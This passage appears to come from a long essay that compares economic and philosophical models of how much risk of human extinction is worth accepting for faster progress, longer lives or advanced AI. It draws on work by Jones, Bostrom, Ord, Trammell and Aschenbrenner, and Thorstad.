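Many people would take this as a decisive objection. They think a view on which billions of deaths count for nothing has left out something important, and they are surer of that than of any argument for valuing progress. Oscar can fairly reply that almost any value looks monstrous when somebody pursues it alone. A person who cared only about beauty would let patients die to pay for a cathedral, but this doesn't show that beauty is worthless. The reply works only if Oscar values other things besides progress, and he then has to say how much weight progress gets relative to them.

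### Mixing progress with welfare

Suppose Oscar gives progress a weight of w and long-run human welfare a weight of 1 − w. For progress he counts the next century's advance. For welfare he assumes that people are equally well off in every year at the ceiling and, for simplicity, ignores the years before it, so welfare alone would allow a risk of 0.09%. He scales each value to run from 0 if the technology fails to 1 if it works. The careful path then scores 0.1 for progress and 0.9991 for welfare, and the break-even risk is

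0.9w + 0.0009(1 − w)

If w is 0.1, the break-even risk is about 9%. Oscar seems to care nine times as much about welfare as about progress, yet he accepts a hundred times the risk that welfare alone would justify. Even a w of 0.01 gives a break-even risk of about 1%. Long-run welfare hardly depends on the speed of progress, so a small interest in the next century gives him a much stronger reason to go faster than welfare does.

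The break-even risk still depends on which kind of progress he adds. If he combines welfare with the final level of progress, the break-even risk at w = 0.1 is about 0.08%, slightly lower than for welfare alone. Valuing progress for its own sake would then make him accept slightly less risk.

The 9% also depends heavily on the scaling. By running both values from 0 to 1, Oscar treated a century of progress and a million years of welfare as equally valuable before he applied the weights. We can compare them in the same unit, a year of everyone's welfare at the ceiling. The whole future contains 999,900 such years. With weights of 0.1 and 0.9, the next century's advance is worth a ninth of that, or about 111,000 years. Someone who says that progress deserves "10% of the weight" probably doesn't mean that they would give up 111,000 of those years for one century of faster discovery.

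Suppose Oscar decides that the century's advance is worth 1,000 such years, which is still a lot. The break-even risk becomes (900 + 900)/(999,900 + 1,000), or about 0.18%. If the future lasts a billion years instead of a million, the break-even risk falls to about 0.00018%. With fixed weights of 0.1 and 0.9, it would have stayed at 9%. So Oscar should first decide how much welfare he would give up for progress, and then work out the weights. If he picks the weights first, he can end up accepting an enormous risk without noticing.

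In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson gives a real example of such a number, his "Faust parameter". This is the probability of existential catastrophe he would accept in exchange for learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions, and he said it might be as high as 0.02. If catastrophe is worth 0, a parameter of 0.02 implies that he thinks having the answers would make the world's future about 2% more valuable. In the million-year example, if the answers stand in for the next century's advance, he would be valuing them at about 22,000 years of everyone's welfare. However, he may not think of the future as a million years of welfare, and he may want the answers partly because they would be useful.

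Some readers mistook the 2% for Aaronson's estimate of the danger from AI. When asked, he did give about the same figure for the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction. He thought it at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity, and favoured going ahead with "extreme caution". That position also depends on how likely the technology is to fail, whereas his Faust parameter reflects only how much he wants the answers.

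Few people could readily state their Faust parameter. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, finds that even high probabilities of catastrophe can be worth accepting, but his reason is the benefit to people now alive rather than progress. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, answers that if you asked ordinary people what risk of dying in an AI apocalypse they would accept for a life of 1,000 years, most would not say 95%, 20% or even 1%, but would find the question bizarre. He dreads policymakers taking such calculations literally. Oscar's calculation would be an even worse guide for them, because his break-even risk can change a thousandfold depending on whether he considers the next century or the next million years.

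## How much risk is worth taking for income and longer lives

Ruth wants progress only for what it brings, so she only has to weigh higher incomes and longer lives, not the value of discovery in itself, against the chance that everyone dies. Economists have weighed money against the risk of death for decades, usually to decide whether something like a crash barrier is worth its cost, and a few have now applied the same methods to AI.

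### Ten per cent growth with a yearly risk of extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones imagines an AI that makes consumption per person grow by g = 10% a year, about five times the usual American rate. Each year that people use it, it also has a probability δ (delta) of killing everyone. They can stop using it at any time, keep the income they have reached, and face no further danger.

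To compare income with longer lives, Jones needs a dollar value for a year of life. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, or $250,000 a year for a 40-year-old with 40 years left. The average American consumes about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption, a ratio Jones calls v.

Another year with the AI gives people a probability δ of losing their whole future, in which each year is worth v years of consumption. It also raises their consumption by a fraction g in every one of those years. They should therefore continue until

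v = g/δ

If δ is 1% and v is 6, the next year's risk is equivalent to losing 1% × 6, or 6% of consumption. Growth adds 10%, so they should go on. As they get richer, v rises, because they have more to lose by dying and less use for extra money. They should stop when v reaches 10, because the loss then equals the gain. Population size and the discount rate cancel out, because the gain and the loss each apply to everyone for the whole future.

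How soon v reaches 10 depends on the curvature of utility, written γ (gamma), which measures how fast extra income loses its value as people get richer. At γ = 1, which economists call log utility, every doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being. At γ = 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before. With δ at 1%, Jones gets these answers:

| γ | Years of use | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
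|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

With log utility, v rises by the natural logarithm of the factor by which consumption grows, so raising v from 6 to 10 requires consumption to grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. (American income per person has grown about 18-fold since 1870.) People should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction for that increase. At γ = 2, v rises linearly with consumption, and they should stop after four and a half years.

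If δ is 2%, the next year's risk is equivalent to losing 2% × 6, or 12% of consumption. That is more than the 10% society would gain, so it should stop at once, whatever γ is. The loss equals the gain when δ is about 1.7% a year. Jones admits that he made up both values of δ, and nobody could tell a 1% yearly chance of extinction from a 2% one. So a planner with log utility could not know whether to run the AI for 40 years or not at all.

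Rich and poor people should also disagree about how much risk to accept. At γ = 2, someone who consumes half the American average values a year of life at 2.5 years of consumption, and could accept a risk of up to 4% a year for 10% growth. Someone who consumes twice the average values it at 13 years of consumption, and should refuse a risk above about 0.8% a year.

### Why infinite income is worth so little risk

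Jones also considers a technology whose entire risk comes when people switch it on, like the one in the opening example. In this version, he assumes the economy would grow by 2% a year without the technology. He even considers a "singularity" that makes everyone infinitely rich on the first day.

If we set today's American consumption at 1 and γ at 2, the value of a year of life at consumption c is 7 − 1/c. A year at today's income is worth 6, a year at twice that income 6.5, at ten times 6.9, and at infinite income 7. Death is worth 0. Infinite wealth can therefore raise the value of a year at today's income by only a sixth, while the gamble puts all of that value at risk.

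If incomes would otherwise stay the same, the break-even risk for infinite income is 1/7, or about 14%. But ordinary growth would take people part of the way from 6 to 7 anyway, which halves the break-even risk to 7.1%. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, makes the same correction to Jones's simpler model, which ignores growth from other sources, and finds that it weakens the case for accepting high risks.

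At γ = 2, the break-even risk for growth of 10% a year is 4.9%, not much less than the break-even risk for infinite income. At γ = 3, it is 1.9% for 10% growth and 2.6% for infinite income. With log utility (γ = 1), there is no upper limit on how good a year of life can get, so people should take any risk short of certain death for infinite income. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that many economists prefer a γ above 1.

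The evidence for a γ above 1 comes from people with ordinary incomes. Nobody has observed how much someone a thousand times richer than today's average would enjoy getting even richer, and such people might have things to buy that we can't imagine. A much longer life is one thing we can imagine, and rich people today would clearly like to buy it but mostly can't.

### Longer lives

A year of life scores between 6 and 7 however much richer people get, so the way to add a lot of value is to add more years. Jones assumes that 1% of people die each year without the AI, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years, and that a successful AI might cut this to 0.5%, which gives 200. He also discounts the future slightly. At γ = 2, his formula gives the following values per person:

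| If the technology works | Value of the future | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|
| No change (2% growth, 1% death rate) | 325 | – |
| 10% growth | 342 | 4.9% |
| Infinite income | 350 | 7.1% |
| Half the death rate, 2% growth | 438 | 26% |
| Half the death rate, 10% growth | 458 | 29% |
| Half the death rate, infinite income | 467 | 30% |

Most of the 29% comes from longer lives. With ordinary growth, a case Jones does not report, longer lives alone justify a risk of 26%, and the extra income adds only three or four points. Jones says lower mortality is "in the same units" as the risk of extinction, so it doesn't lose its value as people get richer. The curvature of utility therefore hardly matters when mortality also falls. At γ = 3, halving the death rate raises the break-even risk for 10% growth from 1.9% to 26.5%.

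These figures apply to Ruth even if she cares only about people now alive. The formula subtracts the birth rate from the discount rate, and Jones sets the difference at 1%, so a planner who discounts by 1% a year and ignores everyone not yet born would get the same answers.

Jones gets a stranger result for a planner who discounts the future less and counts people not yet born. If the technology brings infinite income but leaves the death rate alone, the break-even risk at γ = 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because there is more future to lose. If the technology also halves the death rate, the break-even risk rises from 30% to 91%. Halving the death rate cuts the planner's effective discount rate from 0.55% to 0.05% a year, which makes the future about eleven times as valuable if the gamble succeeds.

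Much of that extra value comes from there being more people. Jones keeps the number of births per person fixed, so a lower death rate makes the population grow faster forever. When he instead fixes the number of people born each year and ignores discounting, doubling their lifespans justifies a risk of 50%.

### Forty years or fourteen hundred

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers a much bigger increase in lifespan. People alive today can expect to live about 40 more years on average. He assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, could give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. At that rate, about 0.07% a year, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years.

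If launching it carries a probability x of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

so the break-even risk is about 97%. Bostrom compares the choice to risky surgery for a fatal condition. The patient might die on the table, but she will also die if she stays at home, and about 170,000 people do die every day.

His general formula is

x < 1 − (q0 × m1) / (q1 × m0)

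where m0 and m1 are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and q0 and q1 are the quality of a year of life before and after it. If superintelligence gave people only 20 extra years, for a total of 60, the break-even risk would be 33%. If it also made each year twice as good, it would be 67%.

The 97% break-even risk depends heavily on counting a year of life a thousand years from now the same as a year now. Bostrom's later models include a "medium" discount rate of 3% a year, which makes a year of life a century from now count about a twentieth as much as a year now. At that rate, the 40 years count as about 18 and the 1,400 as about 33, and the break-even risk falls to 44%.

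People may also care less about each extra year of life when they already have many. Bostrom observes that few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying on the spot. He allows for this by applying a mild curvature of 0.26, a typical estimate from health economics, to years of life but not to income. This would lower the 97% to about 93%, and the 44% to about 35%. Most people would call it insane to accept even a 35% risk.

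### When to launch

So far people have had to launch now or never. If safety research makes the technology less dangerous each year, they might do better to wait, although some of them will die of ordinary causes in the meantime. For people who want only to maximise life expectancy, Bostrom derives the best waiting time as

t* = (1/r) × ln[p0(m0 + r) / (m0 − m1)]

Here p0 is the risk of launching today and r is the rate at which safety work reduces it. If the formula gives a negative number, they should launch at once. It amounts to waiting until the risk has fallen to (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r). With Bostrom's death rates and a starting risk of 50%, it gives these results:

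| Yearly reduction in risk | Launch once the risk is below | Wait if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years |

The middle of the table has the longest waits. People gain little by waiting when safety work hardly helps, and they don't need to wait long when it works very fast. If safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, they should launch once the risk falls to 19%. At that point, another year of research would lower the risk by about two percentage points, but ordinary deaths during that year would do about as much harm as that reduction would prevent.

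The same calculation gives different answers for different people. If safety work again lowers the risk by 10% a year, an 80-year-old with ten years left should want to launch once the risk is below about 48%, but a 20-year-old with 60 years left should wait until it falls to 13%. Bostrom notes that sick and poor people also have reason to favour an earlier launch, so giving extra weight to the worst off would bring the date forward.

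Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after engineers have a system ready to launch, because they can then test the system itself and use it to help with the research. In many of his scenarios the best plan is to develop the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before releasing it, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also warns that a badly run pause could make things worse, for instance by moving the work to secret military projects or by becoming permanent.

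### Objections to the 97%

The surgery comparison is incomplete because a patient who dies in an operation is survived by her children and her city, while superintelligence could kill everyone. Bostrom's calculation doesn't account for this difference because he deliberately counts only people now alive and leaves future generations for later work.

Häggström finds this restriction infuriating, partly because Bostrom's earlier writing did so much to make people care about the far future. He suspects a "motte-and-bailey", which means making a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when somebody attacks it. Readers come away thinking that we should hurry, and if anyone objects, Bostrom can say that he was only working out what one moral view implies. Häggström adds that even people now alive want more than long and pleasant lives, since many of them care about what happens after they die.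 (He also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent, which raises a separate question.)

Readers made similar complaints on a web forum where Bostrom posted the paper. One supposed that people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for the sake of later generations. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, those people could wait almost 20 years instead of 9, which would cut the risk at launch from 19% to about 6%.

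Another reader pointed to a footnote in which Bostrom says that the risk could stand for the expected share of people who die. Under his simple model, it would then be worth killing 97% of humanity for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. Most people would find that monstrous. Bostrom replied that the model shows only that, on the given assumptions, a launch would raise life expectancy at any risk up to that level, not that a 97% risk is "acceptable", and that it ignores how the gains and losses fall on different people. In the same discussion, he said that he regards the person-affecting view as only one part of a plausible view of ethics.

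This is a fair reply about the model, and the paper states its restriction in both the abstract and the conclusion. Still, people can easily repeat the surgery comparison without the restriction, so Häggström's worry about how policymakers might use the paper seems reasonable.

Some of the objections on the forum concern the numbers, and the break-even formula can show how much they matter:

- AI might do worse things to people than kill them. If failure were as bad as 1,400 years of good life are good, the break-even risk would be 49%.
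- The treatment might not reach everyone. If only one person in a hundred got it and the rest lived as long as they do now, the break-even risk would be 25%.
- Ordinary medicine might lengthen lives without superintelligence. If it raised people's remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 200, the break-even risk would be 86%.

Bostrom thinks that if better medicine were about to cut the rate of age-related decline by 90%, it could make sense to wait 50 years for a much safer launch. Ruth should therefore be very interested in research on ageing, which might bring her much of what she wants without risking everyone's life.

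### A planner who accepts almost no risk

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask much the same question as Jones but get a very different answer. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes human extinction or something comparably bad.) They think growth can only become explosive if AI takes over the important decisions, because slow human managers would hold it back. Their planner compares ordinary growth of 1.75% a year with growth of 30% a year under AI, which might have the wrong goals and kill everyone at once.

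With a discount rate of 3% and γ = 1.5, the planner should accept a risk of no more than 0.28%. With log utility, the limit is 45%. At γ = 2, the limit is about 0.001%, or roughly one in 87,000. Jones's limit at γ = 2 was 4.9%, with growth only a third as fast.

Most of this gap comes from how the value of a year of life is set. None of it comes from the curvature of utility, which is the same for both limits. Jones adjusts his formula each time he changes γ, so that a year of life is always worth six years of consumption today. Growiec and Prettner instead fix the level of consumption at which life is only just worth living, and this determines the value of a year of life. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times this level. For an American who consumes $40,000 a year, the level would be about 85 cents a year.

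If 85 cents a year is enough to make life worth living, life at $40,000 a year is extremely valuable compared with any further income. At γ = 1.5, a year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption, or $17 million, compared with the $250,000 American policymakers would use. At γ = 2, it is worth about 47,000 years of consumption. With log utility, it is worth only about 11 years, fairly close to Jones's figure of 6, so the planner accepts about as much risk as his does. If we use Jones's value of life but keep γ at 1.5 and all the other assumptions the same, the limit on acceptable risk rises from 0.28% to about 16%.

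Growiec and Prettner also leave longer lives out of their main calculations. They agree that the gamble would look better if AI reduced other causes of death, but point out that AI might also increase them, for example by designing new diseases. Suppose that one percentage point of their 3% discount rate stands for people's yearly chance of dying, and that AI halves that chance. Even with a year of life worth $17 million, the limit on acceptable risk would rise from 0.28% to about 17%. Valuing life so highly makes extra income matter little by comparison, but it raises the value of the years AI would add as much as the value of the years at risk.

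The 0.28% is also a little less cautious than it sounds. On the same assumptions, the planner would accept 30% growth followed by certain extinction, as long as the extinction came at least 196 years later. At a 3% discount rate, everything after that date makes up only about 0.28% of the value of the whole future, so the planner treats losing it for certain as no worse than a 0.28% chance of losing everything today.

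Growiec and Prettner are cautious about such results because γ describes how individuals feel about changes in their own consumption, and nobody knows whether it also describes how willing humanity should be to risk extinction. Jones has a related doubt. His planner treats a 10% chance of extinction as just as bad as the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person has a 10% chance of dying either way. Many people think extinction is worse, and they should accept less risk than his tables allow.

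### Why Ruth can accept more risk than Oscar

Someone who values progress only as a means can accept a far higher risk of extinction than someone who values it for itself. On the best version of his view, Oscar wants people to go on making discoveries for as long as possible, and in the million-year example he could accept a risk of about 0.09%. If Ruth wants only income, then by Jones's figures she can accept a risk of about 2% to 5% for growth of 10% a year. If she also expects the death rate to halve, she can accept more than 25%. If she expects to live for 1,400 years and doesn't discount them, she can accept up to 97%.

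A person who loves progress for its own sake has reason to accept less risk than one who wants a cure for heart disease, even if loving progress sounds more reckless. If everyone dies, people now alive lose about 40 years each, while success could give them many times that. Oscar would lose a million years of discovery, and success would only bring him the same discoveries 900 years sooner.

Oscar can also accept more risk than Ruth. If he cares only about the next century's advance, he could accept a 90% risk, while a Ruth who expects only a little more income and no extra years should accept very little. Ruth's high figures also depend on leaving out people not yet born. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, finds that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should be willing to take larger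 risks. Binder concludes that spreading safety techniques may not always make extinction less likely, because such people might respond by launching AGI sooner.

### Paying to make the technology safer

A break-even calculation only compares taking the gamble as it stands with refusing it. A patient who would accept a 29% chance of dying in an operation should still pay for a surgeon who loses only 5% of her patients. So Ruth's willingness to gamble doesn't give her a reason to accept a risk that somebody could reduce.

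Jones (2025) calculates in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that if a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of American GDP per head. If the danger from AI will come sometime in the next 20 years, this could justify spending about 5% of GDP a year on reducing it, depending on how well the spending works. In most of the cases he considers, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified, even if future generations count for nothing.

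Jones estimates that during the Covid-19 pandemic the United States in effect spent about 4% of GDP, through lost economic activity, to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Many experts think the risk of catastrophe from AI over the next decade is at least that large. The comparison is imperfect, because lockdowns had a fairly direct effect on infections, whereas nobody knows how much an extra billion dollars of AI research would improve safety.

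Growiec and Prettner arrive at much larger sums. Even with log utility, their planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. That is a little less extreme than it sounds, because an economy growing by 30% a year gets eight times bigger in about seven years, so consumption would always be about seven years behind where it could have been. They also quote an estimate that the world spent around $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020. For comparison, 1% of American GDP is about $300 billion, though spending on these risks has grown since 2020.

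Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, reach a similar conclusion about catastrophes, including nuclear wars and pandemics. They argue that the cost-benefit analysis governments already use would justify spending much more on prevention. They prefer this argument to one based on the enormous value of the far future, which would require people alive today to make extreme sacrifices that no democratic government could demand of its voters.

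## Speed against survival when future generations count

Ruth could accept high risks partly because she counted only people now alive. If she takes the impersonal view instead, delay looks much worse, because each year without advanced technology means that huge numbers of good lives are never lived. Extinction also looks much worse, so it isn't obvious whether she should now want more speed or less.

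### What a delay costs and what extinction costs

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates how many potential lives are lost for each second that space settlement is delayed. Our galaxy belongs to the Virgo Supercluster, which has about 10¹³ stars. If people settled all of it and 10 billion of them lived around each star, 10²³ people could be alive at once. A century has about three billion seconds, so if a life lasts roughly a century, more than ten trillion potential lives are lost per second of delay. If the inhabitants were minds running on computers, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives per second.

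Bostrom argues that anyone who wants as many good lives as possible should put reducing existential risk ahead of speed, even though numbers like these seem to give an overwhelming reason to hurry. Galaxies last for billions of years, and nothing people do now is likely to delay settlement by more than years or decades. A delay therefore wastes only a tiny fraction of the future that extinction would destroy. He calculates that cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years.

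If the future lasts a billion years, one percentage point of extinction risk is as bad as a delay of 1% of that time, or 10 million years. By the same arithmetic, a head start of one year justifies an extra risk of only about one in a billion. This trade-off depends only on the length of the future, because the number of stars and people multiplies the losses from delay and extinction equally.

Ruth could accept a 25% risk for longer lives before, but once she counts future generations, she should therefore accept almost none. That puts her close to the best version of Oscar's view. Bostrom thinks non-utilitarians should agree if they add up value across people and don't discount the future much. He made an exception for the person-affecting view, on which people now alive also have to worry about dying of old age. He took up that case again in 2026.

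### Whether the end moves as well

Bostrom's estimate of the loss from delay assumes that the stars burn out at the same time no matter how soon people reach them. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), the philosopher Toby Ord asks what happens if faster progress also brings the end of humanity closer.

Let q(t) be the quality of life at time t, and let humanity end at time T. The value of the future is the area under the curve,

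V = ∫₀ᵀ q(t) dt

Now suppose a burst of progress puts everything a years ahead, so that people at time t live as they would otherwise have lived at t + a. If the end also comes a years sooner, the new total is the same area without its first slice, and the change is

−∫₀ᵃ q(t) dt

As long as life now is worth living, this is a loss. If the end date stays fixed, people lose the same first slice but gain a years beyond the point where the curve used to stop. For a small advance, the change is roughly

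a × (q(T) − q(0))

This is a gain if life at the end is better than life now.

Suppose humanity has five centuries left, worth 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, for a total of 15. If progress jumps ahead by one century and humanity's end also comes a century earlier, the remaining centuries are worth 2, 3, 4 and 5, for a total of 14. If the end date stays the same and people can reach a sixth level, they are worth 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, for a total of 20. Ord compares the first case to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps improving, because you get to the best songs sooner but hear one fewer.

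Faster progress doesn't change when civilization ends if the cause is external, such as the Sun burning out, an asteroid impact or a supervolcanic eruption. It does change the date if civilization's own development causes the end. Ord's examples are nuclear war, using up resources too early, and the slow build-up of bureaucracy or decadence.

The evidence that progress has improved people's lives cannot show whether outside events or its own technology will end a civilization. Suppose two planets have had the same history so far, including the same fall in child mortality and rise in incomes. One civilization will last until its sun burns out. The other is a dozen inventions away from a weapon that anyone could build and that would kill everyone. Historians on both planets would record the same benefits from progress, but only people on the first would be right to want more of it sooner.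 Ord thinks economists have missed this because their models usually let progress continue forever, so there is always a better year to bring forward, which reminds him of a Ponzi scheme.

Ord doesn't claim that advancing progress is bad, and his formulas suggest that people can favour it without being very sure that the end is fixed. In the example, an advance gains 5 if the end is fixed and loses 1 if the end moves, so it is worth having unless the probability that the end moves is above five in six. The better life will eventually be compared with life now, the surer an opponent of faster progress has to be that the end will move.

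A permanent increase in speed is a larger gamble than a one-off advance. According to Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, if all progress became permanently 1% faster and humanity's end came correspondingly sooner, humanity would lose about 1% of its whole future. For a future of a million years, the loss would be nearly 10,000 years.

Faster progress matters much less than survival. Ord calculates that if humanity would otherwise last a million years, getting everything one year sooner is worth roughly as much as a one-in-a-million improvement in the chance of surviving the near future. He thinks the improvement in survival is much easier to achieve. So for anyone who counts future generations, speed matters mainly through its effect on the risk of extinction.

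### Why going faster might be safer

In Ord's moving-end case, humanity's end comes at a fixed point in its development, so faster progress only brings it sooner. But some dangers last through a whole stage of development, and it makes sense to pass through that stage quickly to reduce exposure to them. Ord notes that an advance that lets humanity skip some of the danger can be good even if it brings the rest closer.

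Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, build a whole theory on this possibility. They start by assuming that the yearly probability of catastrophe, δ, depends only on the level of technology, A. The total danger that humanity faces is then

X = ∫ δ(A) / (dA/dt) dA

and the probability of surviving it is e⁻ˣ. The speed of progress, dA/dt, is in the denominator because a civilization that moves twice as fast spends half as long at each level.

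For example, suppose technology has to pass through ten dangerous levels, each with a 0.1% yearly risk, before it becomes safe. At ten years per level, the yearly risks add up to X = 0.1, and the chance of getting through is about 90%. At five years per level, it is about 95%. If people stopped for good at one of the dangerous levels, they would have a 37% chance of lasting another 1,000 years and about a one in 22,000 chance of lasting 10,000.

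Going back to older technology would not help either. The world was probably safer in 1924 than it is now, but people who returned to the technology of 1924 would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

All this assumes that technology eventually becomes safe. If it never does, Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that catastrophe is certain at any speed, so going faster cannot make it more likely. But going faster can make catastrophe happen sooner. A civilization that stays at a yearly risk of 0.01% can expect to last about 10,000 years, while one that hurries on to a permanent yearly risk of 1% can expect to last about 100. Someone who cares about future lives should much prefer the first.

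Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give a reason to think the danger will fall. Like the planner in Jones's model, people should become more cautious as they get richer, so a richer society should spend a larger share of its income on safety. The yearly risk would rise at first, while people are poor enough to accept it, and fall later. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar curve that some economists have proposed for pollution.

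In their main model, humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ, the curvature of utility, is above 1. Otherwise extra consumption stays so attractive that people never spend enough on safety. In their example, γ is 1.5 and the present risk is 0.1% a year. The risk peaks about 25 years from now, and humanity's chance of long-term survival is about 65%. A sudden leap that put technology ten years ahead would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, because people would skip ten dangerous years.

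By Bostrom's estimate, reducing the risk by 0.7 percentage points is worth a delay of about seven million years, whereas the faster progress saves only ten years. Someone who accepted this model and counted future generations should want faster progress almost entirely because it is safer.

### Risks per year and risks per invention

The argument works for dangers that accumulate over time. A nuclear arsenal is the clearest case, since someone might use it in any year that it exists. Other dangers come from the act of inventing something. If a laboratory creates a new virus that might escape and kill everyone, the world takes that risk once, and taking it early does not make it smaller.

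If all the danger is of the second kind, the speed of progress makes no difference. A hundred inventions that each carry a 0.1% risk leave about a 90% chance of survival, whether people make them in a century or in a decade. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also allow for cases in between by letting the yearly danger depend on the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ (zeta). This is what happens to the total danger when progress goes twice as fast along the same path, with no change in safety policy:

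| ζ | Yearly danger | Time spent on the path | Total danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (risk per year) | same | half | half |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | half | 0.7 times |
| 1 (risk per invention) | twice | half | same |
| 2 | four times | half | twice |

A value above 1 could describe inventions that are more dangerous when they arrive together, perhaps because people have no time to learn from one before the next comes along.

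Whether it is safer to stop technological progress for good also depends on which of the two kinds of danger we face. Stopping makes catastrophe certain eventually if the danger comes from technology that already exists, but it is the safest option if the danger comes only from new inventions.

The technology in the opening example carries a risk of the second kind, because it kills everyone with probability p when the engineers switch it on. Switching it on sooner does not reduce p. Ruth could use Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument only if the technology, once it worked, protected people from dangers they already faced.

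AI probably involves both kinds of risk. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, distinguishes the danger of having a powerful model in use, which grows every month, from the danger of training a stronger model with unknown properties. A pause removes the second danger while it lasts but leaves the first. Slowing down spreads the same steps over more months, which increases the first danger and reduces the second only if people use the extra time to make the next model safer.

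People who want faster AI often leave this distinction out. *AI acceleration*, an essay in the newsletter Faster, Please!, uses Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model to suggest that slowing AI may be the biggest risk of all. It argues that if safe AI takes ten steps, taking them in five years instead of 20 means less exposure to danger. That is true of the danger that comes with each month, but all ten steps must still be taken. If most of the danger comes from the steps themselves, taking them faster reduces the total risk very little.

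### Where the argument for speed fails

Even for risks per year, the simple result holds only if everything that affects the danger speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which safety depends partly on things that improve at their own pace, such as laws and institutions. The yearly danger is A/(1 + t)², so it rises with technology, A, and falls with time, t. If technology grows in proportion to the square root of 1 + t, the total danger over all time is finite and humanity may survive, but if it grows in proportion to (1 + t)^1.5, the total is infinite and humanity certainly won't survive. Acceleration is fatal in this case because technology becomes dangerous before institutions are ready for it.

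This seems a fair description of AI. Companies can speed up model training much more easily than legislatures can speed up lawmaking, and nobody is proposing a comparable speedup for treaties.

The argument that richer people buy more safety has a different weakness. It assumes a sensible planner, but real governments compete. In the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a commenter on an early draft objected that countries may spend money on dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered, however rich they are. The economist and Australian minister Andrew Leigh makes a similar point about companies in a lecture, the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026). He argues that markets will supply too many dangerous capabilities and too few safeguards, because companies keep much of the profit from a new capability, while the benefits of a safeguard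 go largely to rivals and to people not yet born.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept most of this. They say that their result depends on reasonably good policy, that the effect of speed on the risk per invention is ambiguous, and that their argument gives no reason not to regulate dangerous technologies. In their model, growth makes people safer largely because it brings strict regulation sooner. Anyone who cites the model in favour of speed but opposes that regulation removes one of the main reasons for its optimistic result.

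In the newer version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) put the conclusion more carefully. They argue that some rate of technological growth minimises total risk, and that this rate is typically above zero and may be high. Until growth reaches that rate, speeding it up can give people both more consumption and more safety, but beyond it they have to choose between the two. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a world without progress would be safe, but it doesn't show whether we are above or below the risk-minimising rate. Someone could accept the whole theory and still think that, for AI, we are well above it.

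### If the danger never goes away

Bostrom's enormous exchange rate also depends on the danger falling. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that people who think humanity is in great danger have less reason to reduce that danger than they suppose, unless they also expect it to pass soon.

In a simple model from Ord, every century has value v and the same probability r of ending in extinction. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r. If r is 20%, the future is worth only four times as much as one century, because humanity probably won't last long. If r is 0.1%, it is worth 999 times as much as one century.

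Suppose each century is worth v and carries a risk r of extinction, and people can reduce the risk in this century but not in later ones. Surviving this century is worth v/r, which counts the century itself and everything that may follow. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f lowers the probability of extinction by fr, so the gain is fr × v/r = fv, however large or small r is. Even removing all of this century's risk gains only the value of one century, because people would face the same danger in the next.

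With r at 20%, one percentage point of risk is worth five years, whereas Bostrom's figure was 10 million years. Both calculations are correct, but they differ because they make different assumptions about the centuries after this one. For humanity to last a billion years on average, the risk would have to fall to about one in ten million per century.

Thorstad then supposes that the risk stays at 20% for some number of dangerous centuries and drops to a low level afterwards. Cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18% is worth the following, measured in centuries of human existence:

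| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 27 | 0.1 |

He compares someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend with someone who has the same chance on each day of this year. If both can expect long lives afterwards, the first should do almost anything to stay safe. The second will almost certainly die whatever she does today, and might do better to enjoy the time she has.

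Thorstad doubts that the danger will fall so far so soon. He thinks hopes that humanity will become wiser or more united are vague. A united world would have only 20 times as many people to care about as a country with 5% of the world's population, and less than seven times as many as China or India, which each have more than 15%. This increase is far smaller than the change in priorities that the optimists need.

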